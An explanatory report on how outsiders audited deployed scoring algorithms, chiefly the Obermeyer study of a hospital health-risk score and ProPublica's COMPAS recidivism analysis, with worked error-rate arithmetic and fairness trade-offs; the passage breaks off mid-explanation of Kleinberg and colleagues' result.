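# How outsiders uncovered harms in deployed algorithms without the developer's cooperation

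## What is an outside audit of an algorithm?

An outside audit is a test of an algorithm by people who neither built it nor answer to those who did. Hospitals, courts, banks and tax offices use algorithms to score people, for example on how likely a defendant is to reoffend or how much an applicant can safely borrow. Journalists, academics, campaigners, lawyers and public officials have all audited such algorithms. They usually start with very little information, because companies rarely publish how their algorithms work and people who are scored rarely see anyone else's score.

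Five cases show the range. In 2019, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, found that a commercial health score used by US hospitals to choose patients for extra care gave Black patients the same scores as healthier White patients. In 2016, the US news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS crime risk scores with later arrests in one Florida county. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a higher-risk rating. For Gender Shades, in 2018, the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran photographs through commercial face software and found that it misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration used a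 risk model that the state had built and ran to pick families for fraud checks. In November 2019, Apple Card applicants complained that women got lower credit limits than men, but the New York State Department of Financial Services found no unlawful discrimination, according to its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021).

### Who counts as an outsider

Researchers often use the word "audit" more loosely. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) apply it to any independent assessment of a named system against stated expectations that aims at accountability. They count assessors as independent if they work separately from the engineers, so a company's own staff can qualify. They distinguish internal auditors, who have a contract with the organisation being audited, from external auditors, who have none. Only external auditors carry out outside audits.

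The term "third-party audit" can be confusing. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Outsider Oversight* that other industries call a company's check of its own products a first-party audit, a check by a contractual partner a second-party audit, and a check by an ostensibly independent body engaged for the purpose a third-party audit. By this definition, Facebook's hiring of a non-profit organisation to assess its entry into Myanmar led to a third-party audit, but a newspaper investigation is not one, because nobody engaged the newspaper. The audited organisation usually pays for third-party audits of algorithms, according to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026). The audits of AI companies proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would also rest on an agreement between auditor and company, with standard terms of engagement and full reports for the company's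 board. None of the five cases involved such an agreement.

The difference matters because a bad audit can be worse than none. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software that interprets DNA evidence, describes "audit washing", in which an inadequate audit lends credibility to an inadequate system. Even an audit with a sound method can do this. Raji and colleagues cite Clearview AI, a face recognition company that used a civil liberties organisation's test method to advertise perfect accuracy across demographic groups while it faced legal action over how it had collected the faces.

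Outsiders avoid that conflict of interest. But Birhane and colleagues point out that outside auditors struggle to get information, have no special legal protection, and risk both retaliation and attacks on their methods once they publish.

Birhane and colleagues describe the steps of a full audit as discovering a possible harm, deciding what standard the system should meet, measuring its performance against that standard, and taking the result to people who can act on it. In the Apple Card case, complaints on Twitter identified a possible harm, and the regulator later did the measuring.

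### Degrees of non-cooperation

An outside audit involves four parties. The developer builds the algorithm, the operator uses it on people, the affected person is scored and is subject to the resulting decision, and the outsider tests the algorithm. With COMPAS, the developer was the company Northpointe; the operator was Broward County, Florida, where officials used the scores to decide whom to release before trial; the affected people were defendants; and the outsider was ProPublica. The parties are sometimes harder to tell apart. Advertisements for the Apple Card said that Apple had created it, "not a bank", but Goldman Sachs, a bank, set the credit policy and made the lending decisions.

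Outsiders working without the developer's cooperation can have very different levels of access. The Gender Shades researchers had no help from the companies and tested the software as any customer could. ProPublica also had no help from the developer, Northpointe, but Florida's strong open-records laws let it obtain two years of scores through a public records request to the sheriff's office. According to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*, Northpointe disputed the resulting analysis and declined to share its own calculations, which it called proprietary.

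The health score researchers worked with a large academic hospital that used the algorithm and was willing to cooperate. They took no money from the developer, signed no confidentiality agreement that limited what they could report, and didn't contact the developer until they had finished the analysis. The developer then repeated the analysis on its own national data, confirmed the result and began working with them on a fix. A developer that gives no help at the start may therefore still help a good deal later, and its confirmation strengthens the evidence.

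A regulator can obtain records that few journalists will ever see. The New York department supervises Goldman Sachs's bank and enforces fair lending law, and it obtained several thousand pages of records and data on nearly 400,000 applicants. It was still an outsider because it had not built the algorithm and did not answer to the developers.

The Dutch case fits none of these patterns well because the state both developed and operated the algorithm. An outsider whom the developer turned away had no separate operator to ask for the records.

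Some developers resist outside audits. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) mentions that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch ended its investigation of Instagram's algorithms under pressure from Instagram's owner, Meta.

### What an outsider may hold

Obermeyer and colleagues begin their paper by noting that algorithms in large-scale use are typically proprietary, so independent researchers have to work "from the outside" and devise workarounds. These can document a disparity, but they seldom show how it arises, and even more rarely what would remove it. Without the training data, the prediction method and the objective function (the quantity the developer set the algorithm to predict), researchers can only guess at the mechanism. Obermeyer and colleagues regarded their own data as a rare exception to this lack of access.

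Five things could be in an outsider's hands:

- Inputs are the facts about each person that go into the algorithm. For the health score these were the previous year's insurance claims; for COMPAS, answers to 137 questions, some of which came from criminal records.
- Outputs are the scores, flags or decisions that come out.
- Outcome data are records of what later happened to the people whom the algorithm scored, such as new arrests or worsening illness.
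- Group membership means each person's race, sex or other relevant trait. ProPublica took race from the sheriff's classifications, while Obermeyer and colleagues took it from what patients had told the hospital. Where no such record exists, auditors sometimes infer the trait from other information, which Zaccour and colleagues warn is unreliable for measuring disparities.
- The model itself is the code and the parameters, meaning the numbers that training has fixed. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use "white-box access" for full access of this kind and "black-box access" for the ability to send inputs and see outputs.

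The form of the data also matters. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined the childcare benefits model using only summary counts of right and wrong flags for each group, with no individual files and no way to query the model. Zaccour and colleagues report that these counts were still enough to serve as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. In 2023 La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, examined the fraud model of France's family allowance fund with neither outcome data nor access to the running system, so it rebuilt the model and tested the replica on invented typical cases.

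### How to measure errors: 200 invented borrowers

Most arguments about biased scores concern a few rates, which are easiest to learn from a small example. Suppose a bank uses an algorithm to rate 200 borrowers as high or low risk of missing a payment within a year. Half belong to group A and half to group B. A year later the bank knows who missed a payment.

| | Group A: missed | Group A: paid | Group B: missed | Group B: paid |
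|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 36 | 24 | 12 | 8 |
| Low risk | 4 | 36 | 8 | 72 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 20 | 80 |

The base rate is the share of a group in which the predicted event actually occurs. Here it is 40% in group A and 20% in group B.

The false positive rate is the share of people the algorithm flagged as high risk among those to whom the event did not happen. In group A, 60 people paid on time and the algorithm flagged 24 of them, a rate of 40%. In group B, 80 people paid on time and it flagged 8 of them, a rate of 10%.

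The false negative rate concerns only people to whom the event did happen, and is the share of them whom the algorithm rated low risk. That is 4 out of 40 in group A, or 10%, and 8 out of 20 in group B, or 40%. (Evaluators of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, use similar words for the mistakes of a test: Charnock and colleagues call it a false negative when evaluators miss a dangerous capability that a model has.)

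The positive predictive value is the share of people flagged as high risk to whom the event happens. It is 60% in both groups (36 out of 60 people in group A and 12 out of 20 in group B).

A score is calibrated if, at each score level, the average outcome is the same in every group. The invented score is calibrated because, in both groups, people rated high-risk have a 60% chance of missing a payment and people rated low-risk have a 10% chance (4 out of 40 in one group and 8 out of 80 in the other). Obermeyer and colleagues write the condition as E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B], meaning that among patients with the same risk score R, the average outcome Y is the same for White patients (W) as for Black patients (B).

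The bank could tell its customers that a high-risk flag means the same thing in both groups. A critic could reply that reliable payers in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. Both claims would be true, because the bank and the critic have divided the same counts by different totals. Anyone reading an audit needs to know which totals the auditor used and which outcome Y stands for, since a score can be well calibrated for one outcome and poorly calibrated for another.

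### Four claims an audit can make

Public argument about an audit tends to run together four claims that need different evidence.

The most modest claim an audit can make is that an algorithm treats groups differently. To support it, an outsider needs only the algorithm's outputs and people's group membership. For example, if the algorithm flagged 60 people in group A and 20 in group B as high-risk, the outsider could report a threefold gap. To determine whether the flags were mistaken, the outsider would also need outcome data.

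Whether an algorithm's errors harm someone depends on what the operator does with the output. The 24 reliable payers whom the algorithm flagged in group A are harmed if the bank refuses them credit, but they lose very little if it only sends them a reminder before each payment is due, even though the error rates are identical in both cases. An algorithm can also cause harm when it is equally wrong about every group.

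Claims about cause need more evidence. The invented table doesn't show why people in group A miss more payments, or which inputs drive the flags. One common cause is a poor proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. The health score predicted the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for medical need, but less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues could establish this because they knew the objective function, which most outsiders don't know. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), which examines the social network formerly called Twitter, notes that the great majority of platform audits infer behaviour from outputs, so they provide evidence of effects but limited understanding of mechanisms.

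The last claim, that someone has broken a law, needs a legal standard as well as facts. US discrimination law has traditionally had two. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as sex or race, as when a bank sets lower credit limits for women. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that produces unequal results for a protected group without adequate justification. Suppose a bank lends only to people with a mortgage in their own name. The rule doesn't mention sex, but if couples more often put the mortgage in the husband's name, it will exclude more wives than husbands, and the bank would have to justify it. Disparate impact has mattered a great deal for algorithms because a developer can leave a trait out of the inputs, as the health score's developer did with race, and still produce unequal results.

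That standard is now in dispute in federal credit law. The rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act had included an "effects test" for disparate impact since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes those rules, removed the test and stated that the Act creates no liability for disparate impact (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The Federal Trade Commission has since stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims too, Berry reported in August (*FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026). Two organisations, with NCLC among their lawyers, sued on 29 October to overturn the CFPB's changes (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). The outcome of that lawsuit does not affect the Apple Card finding, because the New York department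 looked for both disparate treatment and disparate impact in 2021, under the older and broader reading of the law, and found evidence of neither.

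## How did hospital records show that a health score underrated Black patients?

A hospital that runs a commercial risk score on its patients holds most of what an auditor needs: the insurance claims that go in, the scores that come out, and medical records that show how ill each patient later became. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with all of this at one large academic hospital, and they also knew what the developer had set the algorithm to predict. Three of the four researchers had posts at Boston hospitals, which probably helped them get the records without the developer's involvement. The records were protected health information, so the team instead published its code and a synthetic dataset, in which invented patients follow the statistical patterns of the real ones.

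The sample covered insured primary care patients from 2013 to 2015 under risk-based contracts, which pass some of the financial risk of care from insurers to hospitals. It included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White and no other race. Many appear in more than one year, so the data cover about 100,000 patient-years.

The hospital used the scores to fill a care management programme, which gives patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. For patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent background information to their doctor and asked the doctor to consider enrolling them.

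### Equal scores, unequal health

In their main test, Obermeyer and colleagues grouped patients by score and compared how ill the Black and White patients in each group were in the year the score was meant to predict. They first measured illness by counting active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

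A count of diagnoses is a crude measure of health, so the researchers also compared laboratory results and blood pressure readings. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier clinical trials and long-term studies, the researchers calculated that the blood pressure gap implies a 7.6% difference in overall mortality, and the HbA1c gap a 30% difference.

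The care programme itself could have distorted the comparison. If it had quickly improved its patients' health, the scores would have changed the outcomes that the researchers were using to test them. Several checks ruled out a large effect of this kind.

Black patients in the sample had slightly higher scores on average than White patients, at the 52nd percentile compared with the 50th, although Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported in 2019 that Black patients tended to get low scores. Black patients were also sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions compared with 1.2, so a score that tracked illness would have put them higher still.

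### Accurate about cost, wrong about need

The algorithm used a year of claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and detailed costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. It predicted spending well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059.

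The score was calibrated across race for cost but not for illness. Black and White patients with the same score had roughly equal costs on average, but the Black patients had clearly more chronic conditions.

The score could predict costs accurately and still underrate Black patients because, among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average. Among patients with the same specific conditions, the gap was $1,144. For example, care might cost $12,000 a year for a White patient with four conditions and $10,200 for a Black patient with four. An algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly will give the Black patient a lower score. A Black patient would have to be sicker to get the same score as the White patient, and more accurate cost predictions cannot remove this bias.

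Lack of insurance can't explain why less is spent on Black patients in this sample. Obermeyer and colleagues point to research on poverty, which makes it harder to travel to a clinic or take time away from work and children, and on relations between doctors and patients. In one randomised trial, Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black. The hospital records do not show how much each factor contributes, but they show less spending on specialists and planned surgery for Black patients and more on emergency visits and dialysis, which would fit care that comes late.

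Cost was a conventional thing to predict. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms of this type, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Claims data record costs reliably, but no dataset directly records how much care a patient needs.

This also explains how routine testing can miss such a bias. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health organisations, calls the problem "label choice bias", where the label is the quantity an algorithm learns to predict. A standard check compares predictions with that same label, so an algorithm with a biased label can pass for every group. To catch the problem, someone has to specify what the algorithm ought to predict, measure it, and compare the predictions with that instead.

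### How many places would change hands

Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to show how the gap affected access to the care programme. They compared the White patient just above the 97th percentile of the score with the Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the White and Black patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The swaps raised the Black share of patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%.

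That is the study's most quoted result, and it depends on several assumptions. The simulation measures need by the number of active chronic conditions, so a mild condition counts as much as a severe one. It also assumes, as the hospital did, that the sickest patients gain most from the programme, which the study did not test. And it moves only Black patients in and White patients out, so a very sick White patient just below the cutoff is not moved in.

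The largest caveat is that the simulation uses the illnesses patients actually had in the year in question, which no algorithm could know in advance. The 46.5% figure therefore measures the size of the gap, and a better algorithm might not reach it. Later accounts sometimes miss this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for example, attributes the rise to 46.5% to retraining the algorithm on illness, but retraining had a smaller effect.

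The measure of need is also biased, because patients must see a doctor to get a diagnosis or a blood test, as the 2021 playbook acknowledges. Barriers to care therefore distort these records too, though far less than they distort costs. If those barriers keep more Black patients than White patients from a diagnosis, the records miss more of Black patients' illnesses, and the true gap is wider than the one in the study.

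### Training the model on illness

To find out what a working algorithm could achieve, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in the label they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (spending on emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that would flare up that year. None used race. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

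| Label | Black share of top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing only the label nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. The patients selected by the illness model accounted for less of the hospital's total spending than those selected by the total-cost model, but for nearly the same share of avoidable costs (18.2%, compared with 18.7%). Avoidable costs are more relevant to a hospital that runs the programme to save money, because care management works mainly by preventing crises.

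A biased label also affects which inputs are worth having. Developers often give a model every variable they can get, on the theory that more information can only help. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, proved that this can fail when the label is a proxy. Take patients who are alike on all the other inputs. If, among them, an extra input goes up with the proxy but down with the true outcome, or the reverse, then leaving it out will generally improve predictions of the true outcome. (The proof of this simple version assumes that the prediction is linear in the extra input.)

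Distance from a clinic could be such an input. Suppose two patients have the same diagnoses on file, but one lives far away and rarely visits. That patient will probably cost less next year but may well be sicker, since they built up the same record in fewer visits. A cost model that includes distance would lower their score when it ought to rise. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used the health score data as one of their two case studies because it includes both spending and illness.

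### What doctors did with the scores

Doctors corrected very little of the bias, although they made many of the enrolment decisions and could have noticed sick patients with modest scores. Obermeyer and colleagues found that 19.2% of the patients who entered the programme were Black. If the hospital had enrolled the same number of people at each score level at random, 18.3% would have been Black, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two figures (P = 0.83). If it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level, 26.9% would have been Black.

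Doctors influenced these numbers, but so did administrative matters that affected eligibility, such as which practice a patient attended and whether they lived in a nursing home.

### How the finding has held up

All the records came from one hospital, which was the obvious weakness. Cynthia Burghard, an analyst at the research firm IDC Health Insights, raised this in the Fierce Healthcare report *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. She also asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the hospital used it, since good practice would consider more than predicted cost.

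Obermeyer and colleagues report that the developer, which had the least reason to find bias, repeated the analysis itself on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. This is a total for the whole dataset, so it does not show how much sicker the average Black patient was, but it does show that the bias was not limited to one hospital.

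Burghard's other point is harder to settle because the enrolment figures come from one hospital, and other hospitals may have relied on the score less. But the developer sold the score as a way to choose patients, so the hospital was using it for its intended purpose.

*Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) reports that models trained on a nationally representative US survey to predict high spending have the same bias, and that simple corrections reduce it considerably. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues repeated the original finding with other organisations. They also found a related problem in emergency departments, where a common triage index depends partly on how many resources staff expect a patient to use. The index identified critical conditions more reliably in White patients than in Black patients.

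Milliman, a rival vendor, tested two of its own diagnosis-based models on records of Medicare patients and found no indication of racial bias (Milliman, 2020). Milliman sells the models, so its result needs independent confirmation.

In the most recent re-examination, *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the synthetic dataset to separate two possible sources of a gap between groups. A score may be wrong about everyone with certain medical features that are more common among Black patients, or it may treat Black and White patients with similar features differently. The researchers converted the cost score into a prediction of illness and sorted patient-years into "pockets" with similar medical features.

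They detected no error across the whole dataset because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out in the average. Within the pockets, however, the score predicted too little illness for roughly the sickest third of patient-years and too much for the rest. Black patients were over-represented in that sickest third, and a gap between Black and White patients remained within it. Both sources were therefore present, at least in the synthetic data.

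### New York's letter to UnitedHealth

The *Science* paper did not name the algorithm or its developer, but both were publicly identified within a day. On 25 October 2019 New York's financial services superintendent and health commissioner wrote to the chief executive of UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the score under the name Impact Pro. According to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*, the officials told the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. The outsiders' evidence was enough to start an official inquiry, though the officials had not yet tested the algorithm themselves.

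The New York officials also wrote that the discriminatory results were "unlawful in New York", "whether intentional or not", as quoted in Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. They added that no healthcare or insurance company may produce, rely on or promote an algorithm with a discriminatory effect, according to MLex's *New York officials decry Optum healthcare allocation algorithm as biased* (2019). This is the language of disparate impact, which US courts have applied to proxies before. In 1977 the Supreme Court ruled against a prison system that used height and weight as a stand-in for strength when it hired guards, because the rule excluded women.

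Not everyone agrees that the score broke a rule. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes it as lawful but wrong, and states that no regulator had a rule it violated. The inquiry could have tested the officials' view, but neither department appears to have published a finding, and it is unclear whether or how the inquiry ended.

In its public defence, UnitedHealth did not dispute the figures. It said the researchers had confirmed that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That was true, but the researchers attributed the bias to the choice to predict cost. Fierce Healthcare reported that the company also said the score was only one of many pieces of information used to choose patients, and that the doctor's knowledge mattered most. Enrolment data from the one hospital that outsiders have examined give little support to that argument.

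In July 2024, New York's financial regulator adopted guidance on AI in insurance. *What's In NYDFS Guidance On Use Of AI In Insurance* (Gaul and Potesky, 2024) describes it as covering underwriting and pricing. Insurers must assess their systems for unfair discrimination and look for a less biased alternative if they find a disproportionate impact, Newsday reported. The guidance would not apply to the use that the 2019 letter condemned, because a hospital that picks patients for extra care is doing neither underwriting nor pricing.

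In August 2022, California Attorney General Rob Bonta asked the heads of 30 hospitals to list the commercial software used in their clinical and administrative decisions, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California attorney general investigates hospital algorithms for racial bias* (2022). He promised them confidentiality in return. His request shows that three years after the study, officials knew little about which algorithms hospitals were using.

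### Whether the fix reached hospitals

By the time the paper came out, Obermeyer and colleagues had worked with the developer on a fix. They kept the algorithm's inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. On the developer's national data, the number of excess conditions among Black patients fell from 48,772 to 7,758, an 84% reduction. The researchers planned further unpaid work with the developer and hoped to see the improvements in a future version of the product.

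It remains unknown whether the developer ever sold the repaired version. Obermeyer told the US Senate Finance Committee in February 2024 that he had helped to rebuild the algorithm, but that it was "not totally clear" whether the company was now selling the new version or the original. According to the hearing record, *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care*, he also said that none of the companies with cost-predicting algorithms had publicly disavowed them. When the chairman, Senator Ron Wyden, suggested that 100 million patients were still affected, Obermeyer did not confirm the number, but said he believed that the algorithms were still in use and had seen no evidence of their withdrawal.

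Optum has continued to market the product for the same purpose. Its web page *Impact Pro for analyzing future health risk* describes the software as a way to find people "who will benefit most" from such programmes by predicting future risk. The page is undated but carries a notice about the 2024 cyberattack on Change Healthcare.

In written testimony to senators, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) complained that many developers sell predictions of cost as predictions of health risk or health need. He proposed that public health programmes pay only for algorithms whose developers state exactly what they predict, and that evaluators test those predictions on independent data, both overall and for each protected group. Such tests need only the algorithm's outputs, so developers could keep their trade secrets. Obermeyer has a stake in the idea because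 he co-founded Dandelion Health, which runs tests of this kind, with funding from two foundations, free of charge for developers who choose to upload their algorithms.

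## How did public records expose COMPAS's errors, and did they show bias?

Unlike Obermeyer and colleagues, ProPublica's reporters had no hospital to work with, and they didn't know how COMPAS calculated a defendant's score. They built their evidence from county and state records, many of which anyone could download. They had to use arrests as a proxy for crimes. Obermeyer and colleagues could check medical costs against blood tests, but the Florida records contained no better measure than arrests.

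COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Its questionnaire has no question about race but includes "Was one of your parents ever sent to jail or prison?", according to *Machine Bias*, the May 2016 news story that presented ProPublica's findings.

### Building a dataset from county records

US courts were using risk scores that few outsiders had tested. ProPublica cites a 2013 review of 19 such tools, which found that most had been tested in only one or two US studies, often by the tool's own developers. Eric Holder, then US attorney general, asked the US Sentencing Commission to study the scores for bias. ProPublica ran its own study because the commission did not launch one.

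The Broward County sheriff's office answered the reporters' records request with the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. Because the county mainly used COMPAS before trial, the reporters dropped scores from parole, probation and other stages, which left 11,757 people.

To find out who had been arrested again, the reporters downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth. Researchers at Florida State University had used the same technique in 2010 to validate COMPAS in the same county. Clerical mistakes in names and birth dates caused some wrong matches, and the reporters found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. Jail and prison records showed when each defendant was behind bars and so had little chance of being arrested again.

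For most of the analysis, reoffending meant a new arrest within two years. The reporters counted criminal charges that led to a jail booking and left out traffic tickets, some breaches of local ordinances and arrests for missing a court date. They chose two years because Northpointe's guide describes the score as a prediction of a new offence within that period. This made it harder for the company to object that the reporters had tested the score on something it was not meant to predict.

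COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The reporters combined medium and high into one "higher risk" group because, according to the guide, supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones.

### Who got the wrong label

The reporters borrowed their main test from a 2006 study of a different risk score, in which Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army's correctional services had simply counted right and wrong labels for each racial group. These are ProPublica's counts for Broward County's Black and White defendants:

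| | Black: new arrest | Black: no new arrest | White: new arrest | White: no new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium or high score | 1,369 | 805 | 505 | 349 |
| Low score | 532 | 990 | 461 | 1,139 |
| Total | 1,901 | 1,795 | 966 | 1,488 |

Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 805 of 1,795 Black defendants as higher risk, a false positive rate of 44.85%. For White defendants the rate was 23.45% (349 of 1,488). The false negative rates differed in the opposite direction. COMPAS had given a low score to 27.99% of the Black defendants who went on to have a new arrest (532 of 1,901) and to 47.72% of the White defendants who did (461 of 966).

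The positive predictive values were much closer. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% of White defendants (505 of 854) were arrested again.

Matching errors were far too rare to produce a 21-point gap in false positive rates. A gap also remained when the reporters counted only high scores, not medium ones, as higher risk. The false positive rates were then 16% for Black defendants and 5% for White defendants.

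A separate COMPAS score predicts violent crime. Only 20% of the people with a medium or high violence score were arrested for a new violent offence within two years, and the news story called the score unreliable on that basis. But the rate for the whole sample was 11%, so a higher score did carry some information. The racial pattern was similar, with false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for White defendants.

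### Where "45 percent more likely" comes from

Black defendants in Broward County had more prior offences and more new arrests than White defendants, which might explain their higher scores. To adjust for this, ProPublica ran a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of a medium or high score when the other factors stay fixed. The factors were race, sex, age, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge and whether the person was arrested again in the next two years. The reporters concluded that Black defendants were 45% more likely than comparable White defendants to get a higher score.

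The regression's coefficient for Black defendants is 0.477. Raising e, the base of natural logarithms, to that power gives 1.61, so a Black defendant's odds of a higher score are 1.61 times those of a White defendant who is otherwise the same. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this does not mean that a higher score is 1.61 times as likely.

Converting odds into probabilities requires a baseline. The model's constant, −1.526, is the log of the odds of a higher score for a White man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no new arrest. His odds are therefore 0.217, a probability of 17.9%. The odds for an otherwise identical Black man are 1.61 times as high, or 0.350, a probability of 25.9%. The Black man is therefore 1.45 times as likely as the White man to get a higher score.

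The 45% figure is therefore correct for that defendant but not for all defendants. Each prior offence adds 0.269 to the model's total. For men with five prior offences who are otherwise the same, the model predicts that 45% of White men and 57% of Black men would get a higher score, so the Black men are only 26% more likely to get one.

A regression can adjust only for factors in its data. Northpointe had told the reporters that its formula includes education and whether a defendant has a job, and the county records covered neither. Some of the gap that the regression attributes to race may come from those two factors. That would still matter to defendants, since unemployment may partly reflect discrimination, but it differs from giving different scores to two people with identical answers.

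### Northpointe's answer

Northpointe published a 37-page critique, which mainly argued that the reporters had ignored base rates. In the reporters' data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants had a new arrest, so a score that tracks risk will put more Black defendants in the higher categories, including more who turn out not to reoffend.

The company argued that COMPAS should be judged by how often it is wrong about the people it flags as medium or high risk. It was wrong about 37% of flagged Black defendants and 41% of flagged White defendants. A judge can therefore draw nearly the same conclusion from a medium or high score whatever the defendant's race, and the small difference favours Black defendants.

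ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered the critique point by point. It conceded one error, overlapping time periods for four of 10,985 defendants, which did not affect the results. On base rates, it pointed to the regression and to likelihood ratios, which measure how much a higher score raises the odds of a new arrest. A higher score multiplied the odds by 2.23 for White defendants but only 1.61 for Black defendants.

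The reporters concluded that White defendants with higher scores are more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with higher scores. In their own table, however, 59% of the White defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of the Black defendants. A higher score raises the odds of reoffending more for White defendants, but their odds are lower to begin with.

COMPAS did fail Northpointe's own standard, that a score should mean the same for every group, when men and women in the same data are compared. ProPublica estimated that, among defendants rated high risk, 61.2% of men and 47.5% of women reoffended within two years. A judge who read the same score alike for both would overestimate women's risk of reoffending. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

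### Why the error rates could not all match

Both sides had correctly calculated their rates from the same counts. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that these rates are mathematically related.

Take a group of N defendants and let p be the base rate, the share who reoffend. The score correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. Among all the people it flags, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the number of people who don't reoffend, N × (1 − p), gives the false positive rate, and N cancels out:

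FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720, or about 45%, for Black defendants in Broward County and 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523, or about 23%, for White defendants.

The formula can be used to calculate the gap in false positive rates if COMPAS worked equally well for both groups. If White defendants kept their own base rate but had the Black group's predictive value and false negative rate, their false positive rate would be 0.649 × 0.588 × 0.720, or about 27%, while the Black rate would still be 45%. The difference in base rates alone would produce a gap of 17 percentage points, compared with the real gap of 21.

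If an imperfect score's flags are equally reliable for two groups with different base rates, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal between the groups. Those error rates may therefore differ even if the score has no flaw in how it handles race.

Removing the gap in false positive rates would widen the gap in false negative rates. Chouldechova calculated that COMPAS would have to give a low score to around 70% of the Black defendants who go on to reoffend, compared with 28% now, to bring the Black false positive rate down to the White one while keeping flags equally reliable. In at least some cases, she prefers to let the reliability of a flag differ between groups, for example by setting a different cutoff for each. In the United States, a cutoff that depends on race would invite a claim of disparate treatment.

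Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for probability scores with no cutoff. They set three conditions. The scores should be calibrated in each group, so that about 30% of people with a score of 30% reoffend. The average score should be the same in both groups among people who reoffend, and also among people who don't.

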